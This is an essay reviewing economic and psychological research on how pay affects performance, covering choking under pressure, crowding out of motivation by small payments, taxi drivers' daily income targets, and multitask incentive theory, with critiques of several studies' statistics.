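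Monkeys apparently choke too. *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios* (2021) describes three rhesus monkeys that had learned a difficult reaching task. They knew before each reach how large the reward would be, and they did worse when it was exceptionally large. With these rewards, they failed because they reached too cautiously, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of monitoring.

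*A neural basis of choking under pressure* (Smoulder, Marino and colleagues, 2024) then examined the motor cortex, which prepares and directs movement. As the reward increased, activity during preparation moved into the range that went with the best reaches. With an unusually large "jackpot" at stake, it moved past that range, and the monkeys underperformed. This looks more like over-arousal than monitoring, since a helpful signal seems to have become harmful when it grew too strong. But a monkey that prepares in this way may also reach too cautiously, so the neural and behavioural findings could describe the same event. Recordings alone cannot establish whether the excess activity caused the failures.

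The monkeys choked without worrying about their reputations or guessing what the experimenters hoped to find, so choking does not require either. They had also trained on the task, so choking does not require a lack of practice, though that may have made the Indian players more vulnerable.

### An attempt that failed

Choking is not easy to produce on demand. In a master's thesis at Michigan State University, Katsumata tried to cause it online with the arithmetic problems that Beilock and Carr had used to produce it. Students read that a partner, who did not actually exist, had already done well, and that each of them would get $5 only if the student did well too. They also read that experts would watch a recording of their screen, though no recording was made.

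The 144 students in the analysis were as accurate under pressure as before, and they answered faster. Although 79 percent reported feeling pressure, only 43 percent believed the story. The pressure was probably mild, since it came through a web page and relied on an imaginary partner and $5.

Katsumata also ran an in-person experiment in which 109 students putted golf balls at a mark. More of them believed the story this time (71 percent) and more felt the pressure (85 percent), but their putts finished closer to the mark under pressure. The design may have hidden some choking, because the students were still learning and every block of 20 pressured putts followed a block of 40 ordinary ones. A large effect would probably still have shown. Null results like these are probably less likely to be published than positive ones, so the published experiments may make choking look more reliable than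 it is.

### What a putt is worth

Professional athletes have practised for years and compete for more money than any laboratory could afford to offer. In *The impact of pressure on performance*, Hickman and Metz (2015) analysed 23,596 putts that 568 professional golfers took on the final hole of American tournaments between 2004 and 2012, and calculated how much prize money depended on each putt.

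At a tournament in Phoenix in 2014, Bubba Watson missed a putt of just over five feet that would have tied him for first place. He would then have gone to a playoff, with expected winnings of $892,800 if each player had an even chance. Instead he shared second place and received $545,600, so the putt was worth $347,200.

After allowing for distance, slope, the course, the year, the player and how well he had putted that week, Hickman and Metz found that each extra $10,000 lowered the chance of holing a putt by 0.18 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.04. The effect is clear but small. It implies a loss of a third of a point on an average putt, worth about $19,000, less than two points on a putt worth $100,000, and about six points for Watson. Professionals normally hole 77 percent of putts from his distance, so he might easily have missed with nothing at stake. Hickman and Metz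 estimated a steeper effect for putts of five to ten feet, which would make his loss about 17 points, but they could not distinguish it statistically from the effect at shorter distances.

They found no evidence of choking on putts of more than 15 feet, which players usually miss. They suggest that people who do not expect to succeed feel less pressure. Macera's students in Chile may have stayed fairly steady for the same reason.

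Golf does not perfectly isolate the effect of money. The leaders usually finish their rounds last, in front of the largest crowds, so the most valuable putts also attract the most attention. A nervous player may also roll a long putt gently to make sure of an easy second one, giving up some chance of holing the first. This would reflect caution rather than a loss of skill. Caution is a less plausible explanation for putts of under five feet, however, where Hickman and Metz also found an effect.

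### Darts and arrows

In darts and archery, players have less reason to be cautious, and their opponents cannot interfere with a throw or a shot. Darts players take turns throwing three darts, and the first to bring a score of 501 down to exactly zero wins a "leg". The last dart has to hit either a narrow outer ring or the centre of the board. *Incentives, Performance and Choking in Darts* (Klein Teeselink, Potter van Loon and colleagues, 2018) used data from 29,381 matches to study turns in which one dart could finish the leg. It compared ordinary turns with very tense ones, in which winning the leg would win the match for either player and the opponent also needed only one dart.

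| Players | Usual chance of finishing | Change in the tensest turns (percentage points) | Approximate 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 52.8% | −2.5 | −5.2 to 0.2 |
| County amateurs | 47.3% | −8.0 | −9.0 to −7.0 |
| Regional league amateurs | 46.5% | −4.6 | −7.4 to −1.8 |
| Youth players | 36.3% | −9.4 | −12.4 to −6.4 |

The amateurs and youths clearly got worse, with young players losing about a quarter of their usual success rate. Professionals seem to hold up better, but the evidence is less clear. Their estimated fall is only about two points smaller than that of the regional league amateurs, and the standard error of this difference is also about two points. The evidence that professionals declined less than the county amateurs is much stronger. But the county players were competing for teams, whereas most of the professionals were playing for themselves, and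 the prospect of letting down teammates may add pressure.

For this comparison, Klein Teeselink and colleagues used only each player's first chance to finish a leg. A player who misses may get another chance, but by then the opponent has had another turn and is usually closer to winning. Including later chances would therefore have made the measure of pressure depend partly on the player's own earlier misses.

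Ötting, Deutscher and colleagues (2020), in *Performance under pressure in skill tasks*, found no choking among 122 professional darts players. The 32,274 "dart throws" reported in their abstract are turns of up to three darts each. Their main measure of pressure was how likely the opponent was to finish on the next turn, and they estimated its effect fairly precisely. Facing an opponent who is certain to finish, rather than one with no chance, would probably change a player's own chance of finishing by no more than two or three percentage points.

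This is consistent with the other, larger darts study, in which Klein Teeselink and colleagues also found that an opponent's threat made little difference to adults when the match was not at stake. In their data, pressure hurt amateurs mainly in deciding legs. Ötting and colleagues had only 559 turns from deciding legs, so few that chance could shift the success rate by about four points in either direction. They could not have detected the fall of two and a half points that Klein Teeselink and colleagues estimate for professionals.

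Elite archers score slightly lower in tiebreaks. Bucciol and Castagnetti (2020), in *Choking under pressure in archery*, studied matches that were tied after five sets, in which each archer shot one more arrow to decide the winner. Across 3,645 of these tiebreak arrows, the average score was 9.09 out of 10, compared with 9.15 in the earlier sets of the same matches. Scores had stayed almost constant over the five sets, so fatigue alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

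Bucciol and Castagnetti estimate that scores fall by 1.1 percent from the first set, which is probably too high. They compared the logarithm of a single arrow's score with the logarithm of a three-arrow average. Very low scores are more common among single arrows than among three-arrow averages, and logarithms give them extra weight. Without logarithms, the average score falls by about 0.6 percent.

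Tiebreak scores were about 0.9 percent lower in world competitions than in lesser ones, but no lower in finals than in earlier rounds, which a simple theory of stakes would not predict. Only women scored significantly lower in world competition tiebreaks. Within a match, however, men's scores fell more than women's between the first set and the tiebreak, although this difference could be due to chance. Because these two results point in opposite directions, they support few conclusions about differences between men and women.

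### Opponents, teammates and the last few seconds

Team sports are harder to interpret. *Performance under pressure and its impact on compensation* (Dietl, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) analysed 13 seasons of American professional basketball. It defined high-pressure periods as the last five minutes of a game, or any overtime, when the teams were within five points of each other. Players made 74.7 percent of their free throws in these periods and 73.4 percent at other times. They did about twice as well under pressure on a combined measure that includes rebounds and steals.

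The combined measure is weak evidence about choking because a steal also involves a mistake by the player who loses the ball. If everyone became clumsier at the end of a game, steals might go up. Free throws avoid this problem, since nobody may interfere with the shooter. But coaches decide who is on the court late in a close game, and they probably choose players they trust. Better players might also save their energy for the end, as Dietl and colleagues suggest.

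Other researchers have found that free-throw shooting gets worse, but over a much shorter period. Dietl and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Cao, Price and Stone in which players shot 5 to 10 percentage points worse in the final seconds of very close games. A 2017 study by Toma found a drop of only about one percentage point in the last 30 seconds. Most of a five-minute period is much less tense than its last few seconds, so players could improve slightly over the whole period and still choke at the end. The gap between the two estimates of choking is harder to explain, because they come from the same league and mostly the same seasons. Cao and colleagues found no decline when the score was tied. A miss in a tied game leads to overtime rather than defeat, so players may care more about the consequences of a miss than about how late it is.

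Penalty kicks in football combine several of these problems. Ötting and colleagues cite one study that found professionals scored less often as a penalty became more important, and another, of German cup shootouts, that found they scored more often. Managers choose who takes the kick, and the goalkeeper is under pressure too, so a kicker could choke and still score because the goalkeeper also choked.

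### Examinations

In 2019 Analía Schlosser, Zvika Neeman and Yigal Attali published a study of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American universities have used to select postgraduate students. After finishing the real test, some candidates volunteered to take one more section that would not count. They generally did worse on the extra section, even though the real test could affect their careers and relied on memory and reasoning, which worry should harm most. The drop was larger for men than for women, and larger for white candidates than for Asian, Black or Hispanic candidates, partly because men and white candidates put less effort into the extra section.

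This is evidence against the idea that important exams make most people perform far below their ability, but it does not show that nobody chokes. The extra section came at the end of a long test, when candidates were tired and had little reason to try. A candidate might have lost some marks to nerves in the real test and more to boredom in the extra section, and the comparison would show only the difference. In a cleaner test, people would try equally hard with different amounts at stake. That is difficult to arrange because raising the stakes is one of the main ways to make people try harder.

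### Practice or selection

The sports results suggest that choking is worse among less accomplished players. In golf, too, players in the bottom quarter of career earnings showed an estimated effect of money more than twice the average, while the effect was much smaller in the top half. Experience may teach people to cope with pressure, but people who choke may also fail to become professionals, or to earn much if they do. Klein Teeselink and colleagues and Ötting and colleagues both acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations.

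In Macera's experiment, students randomly assigned to practise the adding task responded better to high pay, which suggests that practice helps. Bucciol and Castagnetti found the opposite among archers, whose tiebreak scores fell by roughly 1 percent each time their number of previous matches doubled. They compared each archer's tiebreaks with that archer's other tiebreaks, so selection should matter less. But the estimate is hard to trust because their model also includes an upward trend over time, and an archer's match count always rises with the date, so their effects are hard to separate.

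A firm that hires people who have already done well under pressure can benefit whether or not practice protects against that pressure. A firm that trains beginners and then offers them large bonuses is relying on practice to protect them, and most of the evidence from sport cannot show that it will.

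## When payment reduces effort

Payment can also make people try less, whereas people who choke are usually trying hard. Researchers have proposed two main explanations. An offer of money may weaken a person's other motives for a task, such as enjoying it or wanting to help. Economists call this crowding out. Or people may work until they have earned what they consider enough for the day, so higher pay lets them stop sooner.

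### A little money compared with none

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from two Israeli experiments in *Pay Enough*, a working paper by Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) that was published in 2000. In one, students at the University of Haifa had 45 minutes to answer 50 admissions-test questions, chosen so that success depended mostly on effort. Everyone received 60 shekels for coming. One group heard nothing about payment for correct answers, and the others could earn 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each. A shekel was then worth about 30 US cents, not the $2 given in a footnote to the working paper.

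The other experiment took place on one of the days when Israeli high-school pupils collect money door to door for charity. The pupils, who worked in pairs, all heard a talk about the importance of the cause and learned that the amount each pair collected would become public. Some pairs were also promised 1 percent of what they raised, and others 10 percent.

| Task | Pay | Group size | Average result | Number who produced nothing |
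|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | None | 40 students | 28.4 correct | 4 |
| Test | 0.1 shekels per answer | 40 students | 23.1 correct | 8 |
| Test | 1 shekel per answer | 40 students | 34.7 correct | 0 |
| Test | 3 shekels per answer | 40 students | 34.1 correct | 0 |
| Collection | None | 30 pairs | 239 shekels | 3 |
| Collection | 1% | 30 pairs | 154 shekels | 9 |
| Collection | 10% | 30 pairs | 219 shekels | 2 |

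In both experiments, people did worse when offered a small payment for performance than when offered no such payment. Higher rates produced better results than the lowest rate, though 3 shekels an answer worked no better than 1. This is almost the reverse of the pattern in India, where performance fell sharply at the highest pay. The average student on the lowest rate earned only 2.3 shekels on top of the 60, and the average pair on 1 percent earned about 1.5 shekels between them.

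The drop is famous, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The difference between small pay and no pay had a p-value of 0.09 for the test and 0.10 for the collection. Gneezy and Rustichini counted both as significant by using a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. The test gives much stronger evidence that participants did better at 1 shekel per answer than at 0.1 (p = 0.0004).

Much of the drop came from people who barely tried. Eleven students on the lowest rate got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six of the unpaid students and none on the higher rates. Without these students, the gap between small pay and no pay shrinks from 5.3 answers to 2.4 and could easily be due to chance. But the best collectors also seem to have been affected. The ten most successful unpaid pairs averaged 439 shekels, compared with 316 for the ten most successful pairs paid 1 percent (p = 0.0025).

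The experimenters also recruited the pairs for the collection in groups of 15, with two groups at each rate of pay, and the p-values do not reflect this grouping. If one group was keener or had a more generous neighbourhood, all 15 of its results would shift together, so the 30 pairs at each rate provide less information than the statistical tests assume.

Gneezy and Rustichini also asked whether people expect small payments to backfire. They offered 53 other students 1 shekel for each correct answer given by someone taking the test, and let them choose whether to pass on a tenth of it to that person. Forty-six chose to pay, giving up money for an incentive that had lowered performance in the results above.

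### How an offer could weaken other motives

The oldest explanation is that payment makes people enjoy a task less. In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci had college students play with a puzzle called Soma in three sessions. He paid some of them for solutions in the second session only, and in the third they spent less of their free time on the puzzle than students he had never paid. Deci's view was that people work out their motives partly by watching what they do. Someone who solves puzzles for money may conclude that the money is the reason, and lose interest when it stops.

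Deci measured behaviour after payment ended, whereas Gneezy and Rustichini measured it during payment. The review *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out that psychologists have mostly studied the effects after payment ends, and economists the effects during it. An experiment can find one effect without the other. Payment might raise output while it lasts and leave people less interested afterwards, or it might discourage them immediately.

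A second explanation is that an offer conveys information. Huffman and Bognanno (2018), in *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives*, note that many theories of crowding out share this idea: the worker infers something that the employer knows, such as how unpleasant the job is. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole gave it a mathematical form in 2003. Leaving out the worker's own private information, a worker in their model makes the effort if

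θ(V + b) ≥ E[c | b]

Here θ is the chance that effort leads to success, V is what success is worth to the worker without any bonus, and b is the bonus for success. The right side is the cost of effort that the worker expects after seeing the bonus. A bonus increases the left side directly. But employers have more reason to offer bonuses for unpleasant jobs, so a bonus also increases the cost the worker expects.

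Suppose that success is certain and worth 10 to the worker. With no bonus, the worker expects the effort to cost 8, and so makes it. A bonus of 2 raises the benefit to 12, but if it also raises the expected cost to 13, the worker refuses. A bonus of 10 raises the benefit to 20, so the worker makes the effort even if the expected cost rises to 15. With these invented numbers, a small bonus is worse than either a large one or none, as in the Israeli test.

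But Bénabou and Tirole did not predict that this would happen often. An employer who understood the worker's reasoning would never pay 2 and get a refusal when paying nothing would get the work done. In their model, when both sides reason correctly, a larger bonus increases effort immediately. The damage comes later, because a worker who now thinks the job is unpleasant is less willing to do it without a bonus. For the model to explain the immediate drop in Israel, someone must have misjudged how the worker would react, as 46 of the 53 students apparently did.

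The signalling explanation fits one well-known survey particularly well. About half of the respondents were willing to accept a nuclear waste repository near their homes, but that share fell to about a quarter when they were offered compensation. They may have taken the money as a sign of danger, but they may also have resented what looked like a bribe. The survey also measured stated willingness rather than actual votes.

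Bénabou and Tirole added a third explanation, social image, in a 2006 model. People who collect for charity may want others to think they are generous. Once collectors receive a commission, onlookers can no longer tell whether they care about the cause or the money, so collecting makes them look less generous. This could explain the result of the Israeli collection, where the pupils knew their totals would become public. It explains the test result less well, because the test offered little chance to look generous.

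Gneezy and Rustichini preferred a more general account, in which any mention of payment leads people to see the situation as a commercial exchange. People then compare the money with the effort, and a tenth of a shekel is too little for answering a difficult question. This account describes the pattern well, but it does not explain how people decide which kind of situation they are in.

### Testing small payments again

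Asulin, Heller and Munichor (2024), in *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior*, repeated the charity collection with 245 pairs of high-school students. They offered some pairs 1 percent of what they collected and others 10 percent. They offered a third group no money, but stressed the importance of the task and promised public recognition. The remaining pairs got no incentive. Pairs offered 1 percent again collected less than pairs with no incentive, and the third group collected the most.

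This experiment is the best support for the original finding, and its design improved on the original in two ways. Asulin and colleagues told the students that the researchers, not the charity, would pay the commission, so students could not have held back for fear of taking money from the sick or the poor. They also separated working for recognition from working for no reward. In the original, even the unpaid pairs had been promised publicity, so they too had an incentive.

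A much larger experiment with a duller task found no such drop. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, recruited 9,861 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for money. For a flat fee of $1, they spent ten minutes pressing two keys alternately, much as the students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had done, and scored a point for each alternation. DellaVigna and Pope divided them among 18 conditions, with about 550 in each. These are the results for the five that varied ordinary piece rates:

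| Extra pay | Average points |
|---|---|
| None | 1,521 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 |

At the lowest rate, a typical worker earned one cent for ten minutes of pressing, yet this payment raised output by 24 percent. The standard errors of these averages are about 30 points or less, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the increase. Before releasing the result, DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict it, and about 35 percent expected the payment to produce less work than no extra payment.

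DellaVigna and Pope also compared the result with a model in which pay adds to a worker's existing motivation. The model predicted 1,893 points, almost exactly the observed score, if the cent displaced none of that motivation. They took this as evidence against crowding out, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because their estimates imply that the motivation to press keys without extra pay was worth only about a thousandth of the lowest piece rate. In the model, workers could have lost all of that motivation without a visible change in their scores. The experiment does show that a very small payment can increase output when people have little other reason to work.

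That condition may explain much of the difference between the two results. Collecting for cancer research gives people motives that pressing keys does not, and DellaVigna and Pope acknowledge that theories of crowding out may not apply to such a tedious job. The comparison groups also differed, because the Haifa students without a piece rate heard nothing about pay for answers, while the online workers read that their score would not affect their payment. If mentioning money is enough to make a situation commercial, every group in the online experiment was in a commercial situation.

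Whether people expect small payments to backfire seems to depend on how researchers ask. In 2004 James Heyman and Dan Ariely reported that people thought others would be less willing to help load a sofa into a van for a little cash than for nothing. Imada, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested this finding twice in *Rewarding More Is Better for Soliciting Help*. The original article was unreliable because nine of the ten p-values that Imada, Chan and colleagues checked did not match its other statistics. Ariely and the journal had already published an expression of concern about the errors.

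In the first test, 2,203 Americans each read one version of the story and rated from 1 to 11 how likely the average person was to help. The average rating was 3.63 for a payment of 50 cents, 7.15 for $5, and about 6.15 when the story did not mention payment. Participants therefore expected people to be much less willing to help for 50 cents than for nothing. But in the second test, where 999 British participants each rated every version, they expected people to be slightly more willing to help for 50 cents than for nothing. The two samples total 3,202 people, although the abstract gives 3,302.

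The difference in design seems a more likely cause of the conflict than the different countries and websites the participants came from. People who see the offers side by side can easily apply the rule that some money is better than none. People who see only the 50 cents have nothing to compare it with and may react to how stingy it seems. This would also explain why most of the Haifa students chose to pay a tenth of a shekel. They were comparing two offers, but the person taking the test would see only one. However, both of Imada and colleagues' tests measured predictions about other people, so they do not show whether anyone would actually leave the sofa on the pavement.

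Small gifts may have a similar effect to small payments. In 2017 Matthew Chao reported that offering a thank-you gift reduced donations in a mailing for a non-profit organisation, mostly among people who had given larger amounts the year before. In an online experiment, the gift reduced donations only when it was visually prominent. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) retested the main online result in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, with 2,441 people compared with 519 in the original. FORRT's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists the outcome as successful. The replication could easily have failed, since only 14 of the 26 findings in the project replicated. It supports Chao's claim about gifts online, but it did not repeat the mailing or vary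 the size of a cash payment.

### After the payment stops

A large payment could crowd out other motives unnoticed, because the money more than makes up for the loss. Researchers can look for this effect by withdrawing the payment, as Deci did. Constança Esteves-Sorenson and Robert Broce reviewed more than 100 such tests and found that the typical sample was only 15 people. In *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, Esteves-Sorenson told Madrian that none of the tests had reported output, time spent and productivity together. A person who solves the same number of puzzles in less time has become more productive, but a researcher who records only time would conclude that they had lost interest.

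In their own experiment, volunteers tasted and rated cookies over two sessions. The volunteers had signed up for no reward except more cookies and did not know they were in a study, so they presumably liked the task. At the start of the first session, some learned they would receive 75 cents for each cookie they rated. They rated 62 percent more cookies than the unpaid group and worked 29 percent faster. In the second session, after learning that the payment had ended, they still rated slightly more cookies than those who had never been paid. Another group knew from the start that payment would last only one session, and their performance did not fall either.

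This counts against Deci's finding, but not directly against Gneezy and Rustichini's, because 75 cents a cookie is generous and the experiment didn't test a tiny payment. The volunteers who unexpectedly lost their payment also seem to have rated the cookies more carelessly, which the number of cookies alone would not have shown. Esteves-Sorenson interpreted this carelessness as possible retaliation for the broken expectation. If so, the surprise caused the harm, not the money itself.

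Huffman and Bognanno found that output dropped among paid workers at a street festival. A start-up had hired 39 people at $18 an hour to persuade passers-by to register for a mobile payment service by text message. After about an hour, the researchers told 20 of them that they would earn an extra $5 for each registration during the next hour only. The other 19 heard nothing about a bonus.

During the bonus hour, the treated workers averaged about 6.7 registrations each, compared with 3.7 for the others. In the following hour, when everyone took a half-hour break, the two groups did about equally well. In the last two hours, the treated workers did 75 and 67 percent worse than the others, but registrations had become rare by then, so the differences in number were small. In the fourth hour, the treated workers averaged about 0.5 registrations each, whereas they would have averaged about 1.6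 if their output had declined at the same rate as the other group's.

Tiredness seems an unlikely explanation, because the two groups reported similar levels of fatigue in a survey afterwards and many treated workers said their motivation had fallen, though a minority said it had increased. A more serious problem is that the researchers put all the treated workers at one end of the street and all the others at the other, to stop the groups from talking. If the crowd thinned out or lost interest sooner at the treated end, the result would look the same as crowding out. Huffman and Bognanno argue that with some 60,000 visitors, neither group would have run short of people to approach, but with only one street, they cannot rule out a difference between the two ends.

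Even if the bonus caused the entire later drop, the drop was smaller than the gain. Measured as changes from the first hour, the bonus added nearly four registrations per worker while it was in force and reduced the count by less than one over the last two hours. An employer who cared only about that afternoon would have had more registrations with the bonus, at a cost of about $33 per worker.

### People who already care

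The effect of payment may depend on how motivated a person already is. Dorner and Lancsar (2023), in *Don't pay the highly motivated too much*, measured how hard members of the general public worked at a task before, during and after a payment. On average, a low payment increased effort as much as a high one. People who were highly motivated at the start lost much of their motivation after a high payment. People with low initial motivation lost none after either payment. A donation to charity instead of pay did not increase performance, but it did no lasting harm.

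In any experiment of this kind, the keenest people are likely to decline somewhat, because people who do unusually well in one round tend to do less well in the next. The useful comparison is therefore between equally keen people who received different amounts. It supports a more specific warning than Gneezy and Rustichini's, which is that large payments can also do harm, mainly to people who were already keen and mainly after the payments stop.

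Chao's mailing also did the most harm among the more generous donors. In *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior*, Yoon and Woolley found a similar pattern when they varied how noticeable incentives for charitable behaviour were, rather than how large. In three controlled experiments with 2,203 adults and a campaign that reached 22,468 university alumni, drawing attention to an incentive was more effective when people had little wish to help.

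These results help explain why the findings on small payments conflict. The drop has appeared twice among students collecting for charity, but did not appear among online workers doing a tedious job. The Haifa test fits this pattern less well because few people take an admissions test for pleasure, though some students may have enjoyed the challenge or wanted to know how well they could do. Its small-payment result is also statistically weak, so it may not need explaining. The risk of crowding out seems low for a job that people would not do without pay, but it is more serious for a charity or a school that relies on people who already care.

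### Enough for one day

A worker can also respond to higher pay by stopping earlier, without losing interest in the work or the money. A taxi driver who aims to earn $200 a day needs to work ten hours when fares bring in $20 an hour but only eight when they bring in $25. Over a month, the driver could earn more in the same total number of hours by working longer on high-paying days and stopping earlier on low-paying ones.

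In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997), Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler reported that many drivers seemed to work fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. The drivers rented their cabs for a fixed fee, kept the fares and chose when to stop. Their hourly earnings varied from day to day with the weather and other factors, and a good day did not predict another, so they had good reason to work longer on good days.

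Camerer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of drivers' hours, the percentage change in hours worked that goes with a 1 percent increase in hourly earnings. A driver who stops each day after earning the same amount has an elasticity of −1, because hours fall in proportion as hourly earnings rise. The estimates were significantly negative in two of the three samples of drivers, and averaged about −1 among inexperienced drivers. The researchers concluded that drivers, or at least new ones, planned one day at a time and stopped once they reached a loose income target.

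Part of this result could come from how researchers calculate hourly earnings, which is by dividing a day's takings by the hours worked. If a driver's record shows ten hours when the true figure was eight, the day appears both longer and worse paid than it was. Such errors produce a negative relationship between hours and hourly earnings even if drivers pay no attention to what they earn. Camerer and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using what other drivers earned on the same day, but the dispute over their methods continued.

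The economist Henry Farber argued in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005) that a single daily wage was the wrong measure, since earnings rise and fall within a shift. He looked instead at whether drivers stopped or carried on after each trip. In the records of 21 drivers, this decision depended mainly on how many hours they had already worked, and how much they had earned had only a small effect.

A sample of twenty-one drivers was too small to settle the question. Farber's *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015) used far more data, drawn from electronic records of taxi trips throughout New York from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked longer when hourly earnings were higher, whether or not the increase was predictable. Individual drivers varied a lot, but few worked much less when earnings rose. New drivers who were worse at adjusting their hours to earnings were more likely to quit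 driving taxis, and those who stayed soon learned to work longer when earnings were high.

This fits the earlier finding that the pattern was strongest among inexperienced drivers. It also means that a strict daily target poorly describes how most drivers behave. But a weaker version of the idea has survived. In 2011, Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng reanalysed Farber's first data set and found it consistent with drivers having targets for both hours and income, based on what they expect from the day. A driver who expects a busy Friday sets a higher target for it, so an ordinary increase in earnings need not lead them to stop early.

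Neil Thakral and Linh Tô then found, in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021), that New York drivers were more likely to stop after earning more than usual, and that recent earnings had a larger effect than money earned early in the shift. A fixed daily target cannot explain this difference, because a dollar counts the same towards the target whenever the driver earns it. Drivers may instead get used to the extra money they earned early and raise their idea of a good day. This is compatible with Farber's result, because a driver can work longer on days when fares are generally good and still be more likely to stop after one unusually lucrative trip.

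Taxi records are also limited because nobody assigns good and bad days to drivers at random. Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette avoided this problem in an experiment with bicycle messengers in Zurich, published in 2007. They raised the commission of randomly chosen messengers by about a quarter for four weeks. These messengers signed up for considerably more shifts but brought in slightly less money per shift. Their total output rose because the extra shifts far outweighed the drop in effort per shift. That drop was clear only among messengers who had shown a strong dislike of losses in a separate test, as one would expect if some people work hard mainly to avoid falling short of a target.

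## When a larger reward for one part of a task starves the rest

Workers can also respond to higher pay by working harder on the wrong thing, like the call-centre staff who close more calls but solve fewer problems. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave this idea its standard mathematical form in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and their workers respond strongly to incentives. Earlier models usually treated a job as a single task, so pay only had to motivate work and divide risk between worker and employer. When a job has several duties, pay also affects how workers divide their attention among them. In the American debate over paying teachers by test scores, for example, opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the test.

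### A worker with two duties

Suppose a worker chooses how much to produce, a, and how well to make it, q. The employer can count output and pays w for each unit. Nobody measures quality, but the worker takes pride in it, worth b per unit. The worker then maximises

w·a + b·q − ½(a² + q²) − γ·a·q

The first two terms are what the worker gains, and the rest is the cost of effort. The number γ describes how far the two duties compete. If it is positive, doing more of one makes the other harder, perhaps because both draw on the same eight hours. The worker increases each duty until one more unit would cost as much as it brings, which gives

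a = (w − γb) / (1 − γ²) and q = (b − γw) / (1 − γ²)

Raising the pay for output lowers quality, because that pay has a minus sign in the formula for quality. Suppose γ is 0.5, b is 1, and the work is worth a·q to the employer, so a large pile of useless goods has no value.

| Pay per unit of output (w) | Output (a) | Quality (q) | Value (a·q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
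| 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the example, moderate pay is best even though nobody chokes or loses interest. Output increases with every raise, so an employer who looked only at output would think each raise had worked.

The best rate depends on how strongly the duties compete. In this example it equals b(1 + γ²)/2γ, so halving γ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises it from 1.25 to about 2.1. If γ is negative, each duty makes the other easier, and higher pay for output improves quality too. Much of the argument about test scores is therefore about whether teaching children basic skills makes it easier or harder to teach them to think.

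The table ignores the worker's effort, which an employer has to compensate somehow. Holmstrom and Milgrom count it as a cost, and they also allow for errors in measuring output. If the employer cannot measure quality at all and the worker still does some of both duties, the best pay is

w = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more output and a little more quality. The C terms describe how the cost of effort curves upwards, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of quality the worker gives up for each extra unit of output, which is 0.5 in the example. The numerator is the value of extra output minus the value of the quality it displaces. The denominator reduces pay further when the measure of output is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r). With no noise, the formula gives a best pay of about 0.71 in the example, instead of 1.25. The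 result can also be negative, in which case the employer would do best to discourage output.

In extreme cases, it is best to offer no bonus at all. Suppose a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works, and an hour spent on either is equally tiring. Any bonus for speed then leads the builder to stop taking care altogether. If a careless job is worth nothing, the owner should pay a fixed price instead. This works only if the builder will do some work without a bonus, so Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point. They suggest that the risk to quality is why home improvement contracts rarely reward punctuality, whereas commercial building contracts often do, because commercial clients can specify and check quality. They also concede a simpler explanation, that homeowners keep changing the plans.

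An employer who wants strong incentives can divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer can benefit from giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with high pay for results, and the rest to someone with weaker incentives.

### Secret inspectors in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) ran the most direct test, reported in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, at five factories in Fujian, south-eastern China, that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. They chose simple jobs such as packing. Managers counted what each worker produced, but they checked no more than 5 percent of the items and did not record who had made them. The 126 workers first worked as usual. They then worked two rounds in random order, one with a bonus for every item above an hourly target and one with only a letter encouraging them to work hard. The bonus came to roughly 40 percent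 of basic pay. Inspectors secretly examined everything the workers made.

Output was about 16 percent higher with the bonus than with the letter alone. The defect rate, which is the share of possible mistakes that a worker made, averaged 0.9 percent at the start, 1.2 percent with the letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus. The difference in defect rates between the letter and the bonus was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

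Hong and colleagues give a much larger headline figure, a 72 percent rise in the defect rate, which comes from analyzing the logarithm of that rate. About a quarter of the hourly records showed no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added 0.0000001 to every rate. On that scale, a rise from zero to 0.1 percent counts twice as much as a rise from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. The researchers report similar results with other added numbers and with the plain defect rate, so quality probably did fall, but the raw increase of about a third is a better estimate of how much.

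This loss may have been worth accepting. If each item could have only one defect, 1.2 of every 100 items made with the letter would have been faulty. In the same time, workers with the bonus would have made 116 items, about 1.9 of them faulty. The extra faults would cancel the gain only if each cost the firm about 25 times what an item was worth. A faulty alarm might cost that much, but a badly packed clock probably would not. The true threshold is lower, because some items could have several defects and the firm would also have to pay the bonus.

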